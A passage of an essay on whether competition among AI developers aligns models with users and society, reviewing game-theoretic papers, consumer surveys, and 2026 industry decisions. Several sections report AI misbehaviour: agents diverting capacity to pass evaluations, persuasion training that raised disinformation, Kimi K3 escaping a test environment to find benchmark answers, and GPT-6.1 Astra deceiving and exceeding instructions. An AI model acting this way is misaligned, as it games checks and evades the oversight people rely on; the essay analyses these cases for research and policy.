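Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold by accident. If developers all aim at the user's goals but err in different directions, their errors will tend to average out. This is less likely if the developers train on similar data and collect ratings from similar people, because they may then make similar errors.

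The researchers tested whether a combination of models can match a person better than any single model. They first had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfectly aligned models. The best combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single model. With real people's film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, although a simple average did worse than the best single model.

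They also used OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as gender, race and climate, together with answers from nine language models. The best combination of models again came closer to individual people than any single model, and adding more models generally helped.

These tests are only indirect evidence for the condition. The theorem is about what developers want users to do, whereas the tests measured how models answer questions. A developer's commercial interest in keeping people on its app may be unrelated to how its model answers questions about climate change.

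### Many users and one model

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users with different goals. Its weaker condition requires each developer's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Each user's goals must also be close to a weighted combination of the parts for her in the developers' payoffs.

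If developers can personalise their models, this is enough for every user to do nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that used only the information all the developers share. A developer can then change what it tells one user without changing what it tells anyone else, so the argument about the doctor applies to each user separately.

If each developer must offer the same model to everyone, the guarantee can fail completely. The proof uses an example like this one. Two farmers, Ana and Ben, can each plant one of 100 crops, only one of which will thrive this year. The right crop is worth 1 to a farmer, an empty field 0.05 and a wrong crop nothing, so a farmer who doesn't know which crop is right leaves the field empty. Two developers do know. The first gets 0.25 if Ana plants the right crop and 0.75 if Ben's field stays empty, and the second has the opposite preferences.

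| Who learns the right crop | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ana only | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With one model for everybody, a developer that helps Ana also helps Ben, and its payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Both developers therefore release models that reveal nothing useful. With personalised models, the first developer can tell only Ana the right crop and get 1. The second can then raise its payoff from 0 to 0.25 by telling Ben. Both farmers learn the right crop, but the developers are worse off than if they had both revealed nothing useful.

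Models that anyone can download and run fall into the second category, since they cannot treat users differently by account. The result shows only that a bad equilibrium can exist, so it is not a general argument against these models. Collina and colleagues also give a stricter condition that rules out the bad equilibrium. One model for all users also works if each developer's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' own payoffs, with no negative weights, and developers can reveal everything they know. In tests on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users, the errors were about 40% larger for the stricter condition than for the weaker one.

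Personalisation also protects existing users from a newcomer with unusual goals, who can ruin everyone's advice when all users share a single AI model. But the economic model doesn't count the loss of privacy that personalisation may require as a harm.

### When a new model makes users worse off

More choice of models can also hurt users on average. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies operators, such as design apps, that choose from a pool of existing models and compete for users. An operator's payoff depends on how many users it wins and how well its model serves them.

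In their example, two operators serve two groups of equal size. One operator chooses a model that scores 0.90 with the first group, and the other chooses a model that scores 0.80 with the second, for an average of 0.85. When a third model enters the pool, both operators switch to it and the average falls to 0.84.

A new model that scored 0.91 with the first group and 0.77 with the second would have this effect. The first operator would adopt it to serve the first group slightly better. The second operator could keep its old model and the second group, for a payoff of half of 0.80, or 0.40. Switching would raise its payoff to half of 0.84, or 0.42, because the two operators would then share both groups. But the first operator's payoff would fall to 0.42 from the 0.45 it had before the new model arrived, and neither operator would offer the second group the model it liked best.

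Wei and colleagues also calculate how large a majority must be for every operator to settle on its favourite model. Let ρ be that model's smallest lead over any other model with the majority, and let Γ be the largest difference between it and any other model with the remaining users. All operators choosing it is an equilibrium if the majority's share of users is at least

1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

If Γ and ρ are equal, a two-thirds majority is enough. A small culture can lose out this way as well as through the fixed costs of serving it. This result depends on operators choosing from a fixed pool, because a developer that could cheaply adapt one model to both groups would not have to sacrifice either.

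More competition often helped in their experiments with image models. Adding operators increased diversity and users' welfare, though welfare never reached the best possible level. Adding models increased diversity only when the new ones differed enough from those already available.

### People whose interests nobody counts

Both theorems by Collina and colleagues guarantee that users get what they want, with no guarantee for anyone else. In the version with many users, each user's payoff depends only on her own action, so the model cannot represent one user harming another.

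Suppose an antibiotic would shorten a mild infection, a benefit of 1 point to the patient, but would also add to drug resistance, a harm of 3 points in total to other people. A doctor who considers only her patient would want an AI model that recommends the antibiotic. Competition would help her get one, and the better competition worked, the more antibiotics she would prescribe. As in the effort model, competition responds to the benefit to the customer but not to the effect on outsiders.

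Under the theorem, competition can protect outsiders only to the extent that users care about them. A doctor who gave full weight to antibiotic resistance, for example, would want different advice, and competing developers would have a reason to provide it.

### Training models to win over an audience

The doctor in the first model knows how each AI system behaves. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what can happen when an audience sees only a message and decides whether it likes it. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

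For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose the message they preferred. In one method, the researchers trained the model on the winning messages. In another, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. Afterwards, they used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other problems.

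The paper's summary pairs each gain in popularity with a rise in harmful content, but in two of the three settings the two figures come from different training runs. The last column gives the harm from the run that produced the gain.

| Setting | Reported gain | Reported harm | Harm in the run with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 5.7% more |
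| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.2% and 8.5% more |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | The same |

The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so a 6.3% gain means the trained model won about 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases, often from a low starting point. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches out of 1,024, which is too few to conclude much from. The rise in disinformation on social media is larger, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

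Some of the false statements were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78.

The pattern was not universal. Llama produced 29% less disinformation on social media after the second kind of training, even though its posts became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. On average, deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

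### How far simulated audiences resemble real ones

El and Zou checked one result with real people by showing them pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to real people, at least for one model and one kind of message.

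It does not show that deception pays in a real market, where a customer can return the watch case, write a bad review and shop elsewhere. Suppose a false claim adds $2 of profit per sale, but each buyer who notices takes away $30 of future business. The claim is profitable only if fewer than one buyer in 15 notices. Buyers will often notice the wrong material in a watch case. Reputation is a weaker check on the posts, because readers will rarely notice a wrong death toll and most lose nothing by believing it.

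The experiments also involve less competition than the paper's language suggests. Each model learned from contests between its own messages, and no rival responded by exposing a false claim. The experiments show that training for an audience's approval can reward falsehood, much as training on users' ratings can reward flattery. Real competitors might worsen this problem by copying whatever works, or reduce it by advertising their own honesty.

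Companies can also refuse to take part. When the researchers tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the job, though the researchers report no comparable restriction on sales or social media content.

Simulated audiences may become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them. A seller's model would then have to persuade another model, so a simulation would closely resemble the real market. The effect on deception would depend on whether the buyer's agent checked the seller's claims.

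### Prices and a risk that everyone shares

In Pinter's model of disobedient AI agents, an agent with computing capacity A diverts an amount b from its owner's work, for instance to pass an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. It chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and f is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The number m is the share of income that firms expect to keep after allowing for a loss that could hit all of them.

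Changes in wages limit how much capacity the agents divert. When agents at many software firms divert capacity, the firms need fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful capacity more profitable. Since each agent gives some weight to profit, it then has more reason to do useful work.

The shared risk has the opposite effect. Suppose a common loss would destroy half of all income, and diversion raises its probability from 10% to 50%. Then m falls from 0.95 to 0.75, so useful work becomes about a fifth less attractive to the agent, while its reward for passing the evaluation stays the same. Diversion can therefore encourage more diversion. In one illustration, the same economy could settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of their capacity, though Pinter chose extreme numbers for that case, including a loss that destroys 99% of output.

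The main policy result is that firms may invest too much in AI, because each ignores the effect of its own investment on wages and on the common risk. In the one-industry version, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong. In a numerical example, the best level of capacity is about 14% below what firms choose.

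With two industries, adding AI capacity in one can reduce total diversion. If makers of electronic devices install more AI capacity and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives agents at software firms more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry raises welfare, while the same charge in the other lowers it, so a government would need detailed knowledge to choose the right industry to charge.

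Firms can also pay for checks that make it harder for agents to profit from diversion. More checking at every firm doesn't always help, because it leads to more useful work, which raises wages and makes further useful work less profitable. But in the one-industry version, moving a little money from new capacity to checking raises welfare, because it reduces the shared risk without reducing useful output.

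To roughly estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four language models for three assessments each of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. The shared risk increased diversion by at most about 0.13 percentage points, so by these estimates it would do little to offset the effect of prices.

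These figures are guesses by language models, not measurements. The low level of diversion came mostly from the models' own guesses, so it does not show that prices keep diversion low. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of the models that answered. Their less favourable scenarios were also far worse, and two of the 36 implied about a 68% or 83% chance of a common loss. The theory is more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to prices.

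### Races between developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could also lead companies to invest too little in making their systems safe and good for society before releasing them. They described this as a collective action problem, in which the best choice for each company individually leaves all of them worse off.

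Suppose two developers can each take their time or rush. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| First developer rushes | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever its rival does, each developer gets more by rushing. They both end up with 3, although both could have had 6.

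Askell and colleagues identify five things that make developers more likely to cooperate: trusting each other more, gaining more when everyone is careful, losing more when everyone rushes, losing less by being careful alone, and gaining less by rushing alone. For example, if fines or lost customers cut the payoff from rushing alone from 8 to 5, a developer would do better to be careful whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too.

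The argument depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. If customers punish a careless developer quickly enough, rushing is unprofitable and there is no dilemma. Cooperation also has risks, since companies that agree to slow down could agree to keep prices high too.

### Why the models disagree

The models disagree about competition mainly because they study different situations.

| Work | What companies or agents gain from | What users or buyers know | Effect of competition |
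|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues, one user | The user's decision | How every model behaves | Nearly as good for the user as perfect alignment, if biases offset each other |
| Collina and colleagues, many users | Every user's decision | How the models open to them behave | Similar with personalised models, but possibly useless with one model for all |
| Wei and colleagues | Winning users and serving them well | Which operator suits them best | A new model can leave users worse off on average |
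| El and Zou | An audience's approval | Only the messages | More persuasion, often with more falsehood |
| Pinter | Profit and an unauthorised reward | Firms know their agents' goals but cannot control them | Prices restrain agents, and shared risk weakens the restraint |
| Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | Releasing before rivals | Little role in the argument | Too little care, unless developers can cooperate |

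A company choosing a coding assistant is fairly close to the doctor in the first model. It can try several products on its own work, measure the results and switch. Someone who asks whether she was right to shout at her brother is closer to El and Zou's audience, because she sees an answer she likes and can't easily find out whether it was good advice. A developer selling the same model to both could therefore face useful competition in the first market and harmful competition in the second.

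Independent tests of how often assistants flatter people would make the second market more like the first, but they would do little for the brother, who is not choosing the product.

Adding competitors helps most when their interests differ from those of the existing ones. Another drug company that also wanted to sell drugs would not tell the doctor about physiotherapy. A hospital that wanted only the best treatment would tell her, and in the first model that one hospital would be enough, provided it was as well informed as the companies and the doctor knew how its AI behaved. This is an argument for having at least one developer with a different source of income, such as a public body. But if the hospital's AI also advised against antibiotics for the sake of other people, a doctor who cared only about her own patient could ignore it and use a rival's.

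## What customers and developers have done in practice

The most favourable models of competition assume that users know how each AI system behaves. In practice, buyers can read an assistant's answers but cannot easily tell how often it flatters people, what it leaves out of a history lesson, or whether it is fair to someone a user complains about. If buyers cannot recognise good behaviour, a developer may earn nothing extra for it.

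George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the slang for bad used cars. Suppose half of all assistants are careful and half are careless. A careful one is worth $30 a month to its user and costs $22 to provide. A careless one is worth $10 and costs $8. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $20. Careful developers then lose at least $2 a month on every customer, so they cut corners or leave the market. Buyers come to expect careless assistants and pay only $10. Each sale now creates $2 of value a month instead of the $8 a careful assistant would have created.

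Buyers of used cars can't easily judge quality, so sellers offer warranties and inspections and build reputations. AI assistants are easier to judge because people use them daily and can try several for free. This works well for coding, where users can see whether a program runs, but badly for personal advice, where they may never learn whether the advice was good. Economists call such advice a credence good, meaning that buyers have to take its quality on trust even after using it.

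### What users say they would pay for

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who were using AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works for Profound, a firm that helps companies track how AI assistants mention them. The participants came from an online panel, and Zou weighted their answers to match the estimated age and education of AI users.

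| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users on a paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 32% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 18% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 28% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 21% |

Participants also ranked the assistants by trust. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but not used it. That gap of 35 percentage points was the largest for any assistant, and ChatGPT's was 24 points. Among people who ranked both, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT.

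People may learn from experience which assistants deserve trust, in which case reputation partly substitutes for inspection, or they may choose assistants they already trust. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Trust is also an unreliable sign that an assistant behaves well, since people in the sycophancy experiments trusted the flattering models more.

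Trust has not brought Claude a large share of the market, and its users are hardly more likely than ChatGPT's to be on a paid plan. Claude does much better in coding, where it is the main assistant for 33% of tasks, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. This is roughly what one would expect from Akerlof's argument, because coding is where customers can check what they are getting.

Zou also ran an experiment to put prices on privacy. Each participant made six choices between two invented plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou's model gives each plan a value of

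V = b₁ × human review + b₂ × training + b₃ × sponsored content + b₄ × price

and estimates the b's that best explain people's choices. Dividing b₁ by b₄ gives the price cut that would make up for human review. Participants were 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan without human reviewers, and about 1 point less likely to choose a plan for each extra dollar it cost. Keeping reviewers out was therefore worth about $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of keeping reviewers out rose to $15.24.

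Participants didn't spend real money, and the estimates leave out the cases in which they wanted neither plan. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant was trained on those conversations. People who did know used an average of 0.34 more privacy tools, out of five, than equally concerned people who didn't. Zou concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of information. That is plausible, although some people probably learned the policy while looking for the privacy settings.

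Even taken at face value, the $11.20 mostly reflects a benefit to the buyer. When a woman tells an assistant about her brother, her privacy protects his secrets as well as her own, but the survey measures only what that privacy is worth to her. Privacy could even harm outsiders, because a human reviewer might be the person who notices that an assistant is helping someone harass a neighbour.

### Whether buyers pay for benefits to strangers

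Studies of other products come closer to measuring what buyers will pay to benefit strangers. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) varied labels and prices in an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a meaningless one. Buyers of the more expensive coffee accepted an 8% price rise, but sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%.

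*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market in which the cheaper way of making a product harmed a third person. Many buyers in Switzerland paid more for the harmless version, and they mostly continued to do so when more sellers competed. But people showed less concern for the third person when trading in the market than when making a similar choice on their own. Harmful production was more common when the researchers repeated the experiment in China.

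Some customers do pay to benefit strangers, which weakens but does not overturn the second premise of the market-failure argument. In the earlier effort model, the developer spends $4 million on public values when $16 million would be best for society. If customers would pay for a tenth of the benefit to others, the developer would raise its spending to only $4.84 million. Coffee buyers could also rely on a certified label, while buyers of AI assistants have no equally familiar guide to how an assistant treats other people.

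### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers sometimes accept costs that few customers have asked them to accept. Their motives are hard to establish because a company can give up revenue now to protect revenue later. Suppose withholding a faulty model costs $300 million in sales but removes a one-in-ten chance of a scandal costing $5 billion. Withholding it saves the company $200 million on average, so even a developer that cared only about profit would withhold it.

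Moonshot, a Beijing company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can run and modify them. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had learned to hack, without anyone intending it, from security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

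The company then measured the difference on its own test. The model received a short hint and the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

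The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and Maier rightly calls the effect modest.

The commercial cost also looks modest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The with-and-without comparison Maier describes covers only hacking, so it does not show how much ordinary coding ability Moonshot gave up. Security firms that wanted a strong tool for finding flaws did get a weaker product than Moonshot could have sold them.

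Moonshot's stated reason was that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard permits more hacking ability as rivals' closed models improve. Proposed export controls may also have influenced the decision. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China had proposed them a week earlier, including restrictions on AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have begun the removal before then, but it may have expected the rules.

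Moonshot also had a reputation to repair. Constantin writes that the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Conviction, politics and prudence all gave Moonshot reason to do the same thing, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Whatever the motive, this decision mostly protects people who are not Moonshot's customers, which makes it a better example of social alignment than most. It also fits the rule for acting early. Moonshot cannot recall downloaded weights, so a later repair would have been nearly impossible.

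### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

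The model's fault was closely tied to its selling point. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, a strength that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

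OpenAI probably gave up less by holding a model back than the headlines suggested, because it was already turning customers away. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* reports that demand for Astra was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

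OpenAI also had reasons to look responsible. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped an isolated test environment. Siddiqui mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Reputation alone could therefore have been reason enough, though none of this shows that the safety concerns were insincere.

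Revenue could also have been a sufficient reason for OpenAI's decision, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or opens applications without permission. These failures of direct alignment hurt paying customers first. The decision also benefits any outsiders the agent would otherwise have contacted or misled, but OpenAI did not need to care about them to make it.

A stricter test would be a long delay that customers did not want. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff in September about the idea of a safety pause coordinated with rivals, which might be hard to agree on. His interest in coordination fits the account of AI development as a race.

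Both decisions addressed safety risks that could have caused a scandal within weeks of release. They are weak evidence that a developer would make a similar sacrifice to support a small language or to describe a community's past accurately, where the damage would be slow and people might never trace it to the model.

### Published rules of behaviour

Companies' written rules for their models come closer to public values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, cover honesty, flattery and political controversy as well as dangerous requests. Both companies have given up copyright in the texts, so rivals can use them without paying. Anthropic also concedes in its constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

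Companies spend little to publish rules, but they can lose revenue by following them when customers want something else. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update. The rule did not prevent the release, but it allowed critics to hold the company to its own standard. Published rules reduce the lemons problem only if outsiders can check how often a model follows them, which requires independent tests.

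Several motives are plausible here as well. Business customers want to know what a model will do before they build on it, and a public document reassures regulators. Anthropic's constitution also discusses Claude's nature and possible moral status at length, which few customers probably asked for, and this suggests some conviction. The discussion could also help the company stand out from its rivals.

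In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), the researcher Jessica Dai argued that the methods companies describe as alignment, such as training on people's preferences, largely serve to make a product that people will pay for. The need to sell products can then draw alignment research away from the dangers that were supposed to justify it.

This accurately describes much of the work. Preference training helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that millions of people pay for. But the same training can also serve safety, because a model that reliably does what its user asks is safer for the user as well as easier to sell. Dai's criticism is strongest where safety and sales conflict, as they do over flattery. It does not fit Moonshot's data removal, which made the product worse at something some customers value.

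### Advertising in assistants

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to American adults using the free version of ChatGPT or its cheapest paid plan. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it will label ads and keep them separate from answers, and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also keeps ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics.

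OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The number of advertisers that had used ChatGPT Ads rose from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, to more than 100,000 by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

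One billion dollars a year, spread over ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, is less than $1 per user. Zou's participants valued the absence of sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, or about $78 a year. The comparison is very rough because Zou's figure is hypothetical, comes from Americans, and concerns sponsored content inside the answers, while OpenAI shows ads separately and only to some users. Still, the gap is so wide that richer users may well value avoiding ads at more than OpenAI earns by showing them.

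Those users can pay to avoid ads, but people who cannot afford a subscription may have access to a good assistant only because of ads. OpenAI's main justification for ads is wider access. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices in Zou's experiment. Wider access counts in advertising's favour by the public-value standard.

The main objection to advertising in an AI assistant is that it would change the developer's incentives. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which promises to keep Claude free of ads, gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant would normally look for the cause, but ads would also give it a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads shown outside the answer reward a developer for keeping people in conversation, although the most useful conversation may be short. It also expects advertising to spread once a company's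 revenue targets depend on it.

OpenAI has tried to rule this out. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* lists a commitment not to optimise for engagement among OpenAI's advertising principles. The commitment matters if OpenAI keeps it, but outsiders cannot check because they cannot see how the company trains and selects its models. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures. Trust would also not fall if ads changed answers too subtly for users to notice.

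Anthropic's refusal to run ads deserves the same scepticism. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and 7% of users choose Claude as their main assistant, so it has a much smaller audience than OpenAI to sell to advertisers. It therefore gives up less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would, and the promise may attract customers. Anthropic has also left itself room to reverse the decision, saying only that it would be open about its reasons.

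Other developers have gone further than either, with less discussion. Microsoft put ads in its chatbot in 2023. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to target ads in most countries.

### Ethics teams and jobs for humanists

Korinek and Balwit pointed to the ethics teams at AI companies, but some companies have closed theirs. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

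The work sometimes continues after a team closes. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta moved most of its team's members to work on generative AI. But staff who move into a product group answer to managers with release dates to meet. The closures suggest that companies can easily cut this spending when they want to save money or move faster, as one would expect of work that brings in little revenue.

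Jobs for people trained in the humanities measure demand for humanistic knowledge more directly. In a February interview, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that studying the humanities was "more important than ever". The historian Chloe Northrop then looked at the company's job advertisements and wrote about them on the blog of NACBS, a society for British studies. *The Humanities Paradox in AI* describes dozens of openings for machine-learning researchers and engineers, and a few in policy and operations. None explicitly asked for training in history, philosophy, English or another humanities subject.

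This check covered one company's website on one occasion, and it counted job advertisements rather than staff. A developer can hire a philosopher under the title of researcher. The NACBS essay cites Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's values and behaviour at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind has employed the political philosopher Iason Gabriel. Both work mainly on ethics and how models should behave, so their jobs are weak evidence of demand for historians or literary scholars, whose knowledge is further from the usual concerns of safety research.

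Northrop's more interesting point is about the qualities Amodei praised, which were curiosity, good communication and emotional intelligence. Plenty of engineers have those qualities, so a company that wants only good communicators doesn't need to hire historians. A historian's particular skill is weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence.

Companies could reply that few humanities scholars apply, that many who do lack the technical skill to work with engineers, and that investors would ask how much revenue the post would bring in. Northrop accepts that these constraints are real but thinks they are partly self-perpetuating, because scholars don't train for jobs that don't exist. Developers may also hesitate to train a historian whom a rival could then hire.

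A developer may get more knowledge for the same money by paying outside scholars to assess a dataset or write a test than by having its own history department. But an outside adviser usually has less say over what the company releases.

### What public-benefit status can do

A company's legal form might protect spending that earns no profit. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, is a Delaware public-benefit corporation, according to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's main business, which has had the same legal form since 2025.

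Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The directors could openly approve the oral history archive from the earlier example for its wider benefit, even though it would lose the developer $1 million.

The directors could also turn down the archive. The people who would have gained from it have no right to sue, because only shareholders can bring a case for failure to balance the three interests. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also give directors wide discretion if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. The law therefore lets a developer spend money on outsiders but does little to require it.

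Even the permission adds less than it seems to, because the directors of an ordinary company such as Microsoft or Google's parent, Alphabet, can usually defend a $1 million loss on an archive as good for the company's reputation. The status matters more for large sacrifices, or when someone offers to buy the company. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024 after starting as a public-benefit corporation in Nevada.

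As a further safeguard, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In principle, they could replace directors who neglected its mission, which ordinary shareholders would have no financial reason to do.

The prospectus shows that the trust's power is limited. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust takes control only when enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and neither is the same as a body for cultural values.

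The arrangement protects managers from new shareholders who might want them to cut unprofitable work. This preserves the founders' judgement, so the arrangement's value to society depends on how good that judgement is. The founders and employees, who can overrule the trust, also own shares, so they have a financial interest that the trustees lack. OpenAI's foundation similarly holds a large stake in the business it is supposed to restrain, although it could spend its gains on public goods that the business would not fund.

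A stock market listing makes some of a company's conduct easier for outsiders to check. A listed company must publish regular accounts and describe its main risks, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. But the rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, which is unlikely to include a model's poor performance in Wolof.

Pressure to earn money does not depend on shareholders' votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the sale at $131 billion. Most of the difference will have to come from customers or from new investors, who will want evidence that Anthropic has customers. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

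## What regulation requires and what it has changed

A developer that won't slow down alone may accept a rule that slows its rivals too. In the earlier example of a race, a developer earned 8 points by rushing while its rival was careful, and 6 if both were careful. Suppose the government fines any developer that rushes 3 points. Rushing alone now earns 5 and rushing together earns nothing, so each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does, and neither pays the fine.

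Regulation works only if the government can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and wants developers to be careful about the right things.

### How a law reaches a design decision

| Tool | How it changes the developer's choice | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or design duty | Makes an option illegal or a safeguard compulsory | Before release, if the developer expects someone to check |
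| Disclosure | Lets buyers, critics and courts see what the developer did | At release, using records from design time |
| Liability | Makes the developer pay the people it harms | After harm, though the prospect can influence design |
| Public purchasing | Offers revenue for meeting a condition | Before the sale, for developers that want the contract |
| Licensed private regulators | Makes the developer buy supervision from an approved company | Before and after release |

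Liability is close to the economist's remedy of charging developers for the harm they do, but developers often escape it. Courts could correct for this with larger awards. If victims win only one case in five, awarding five times the harm would make the developer pay, on average, for all the harm it does. But courts rarely award that much, and a small start-up couldn't pay it.

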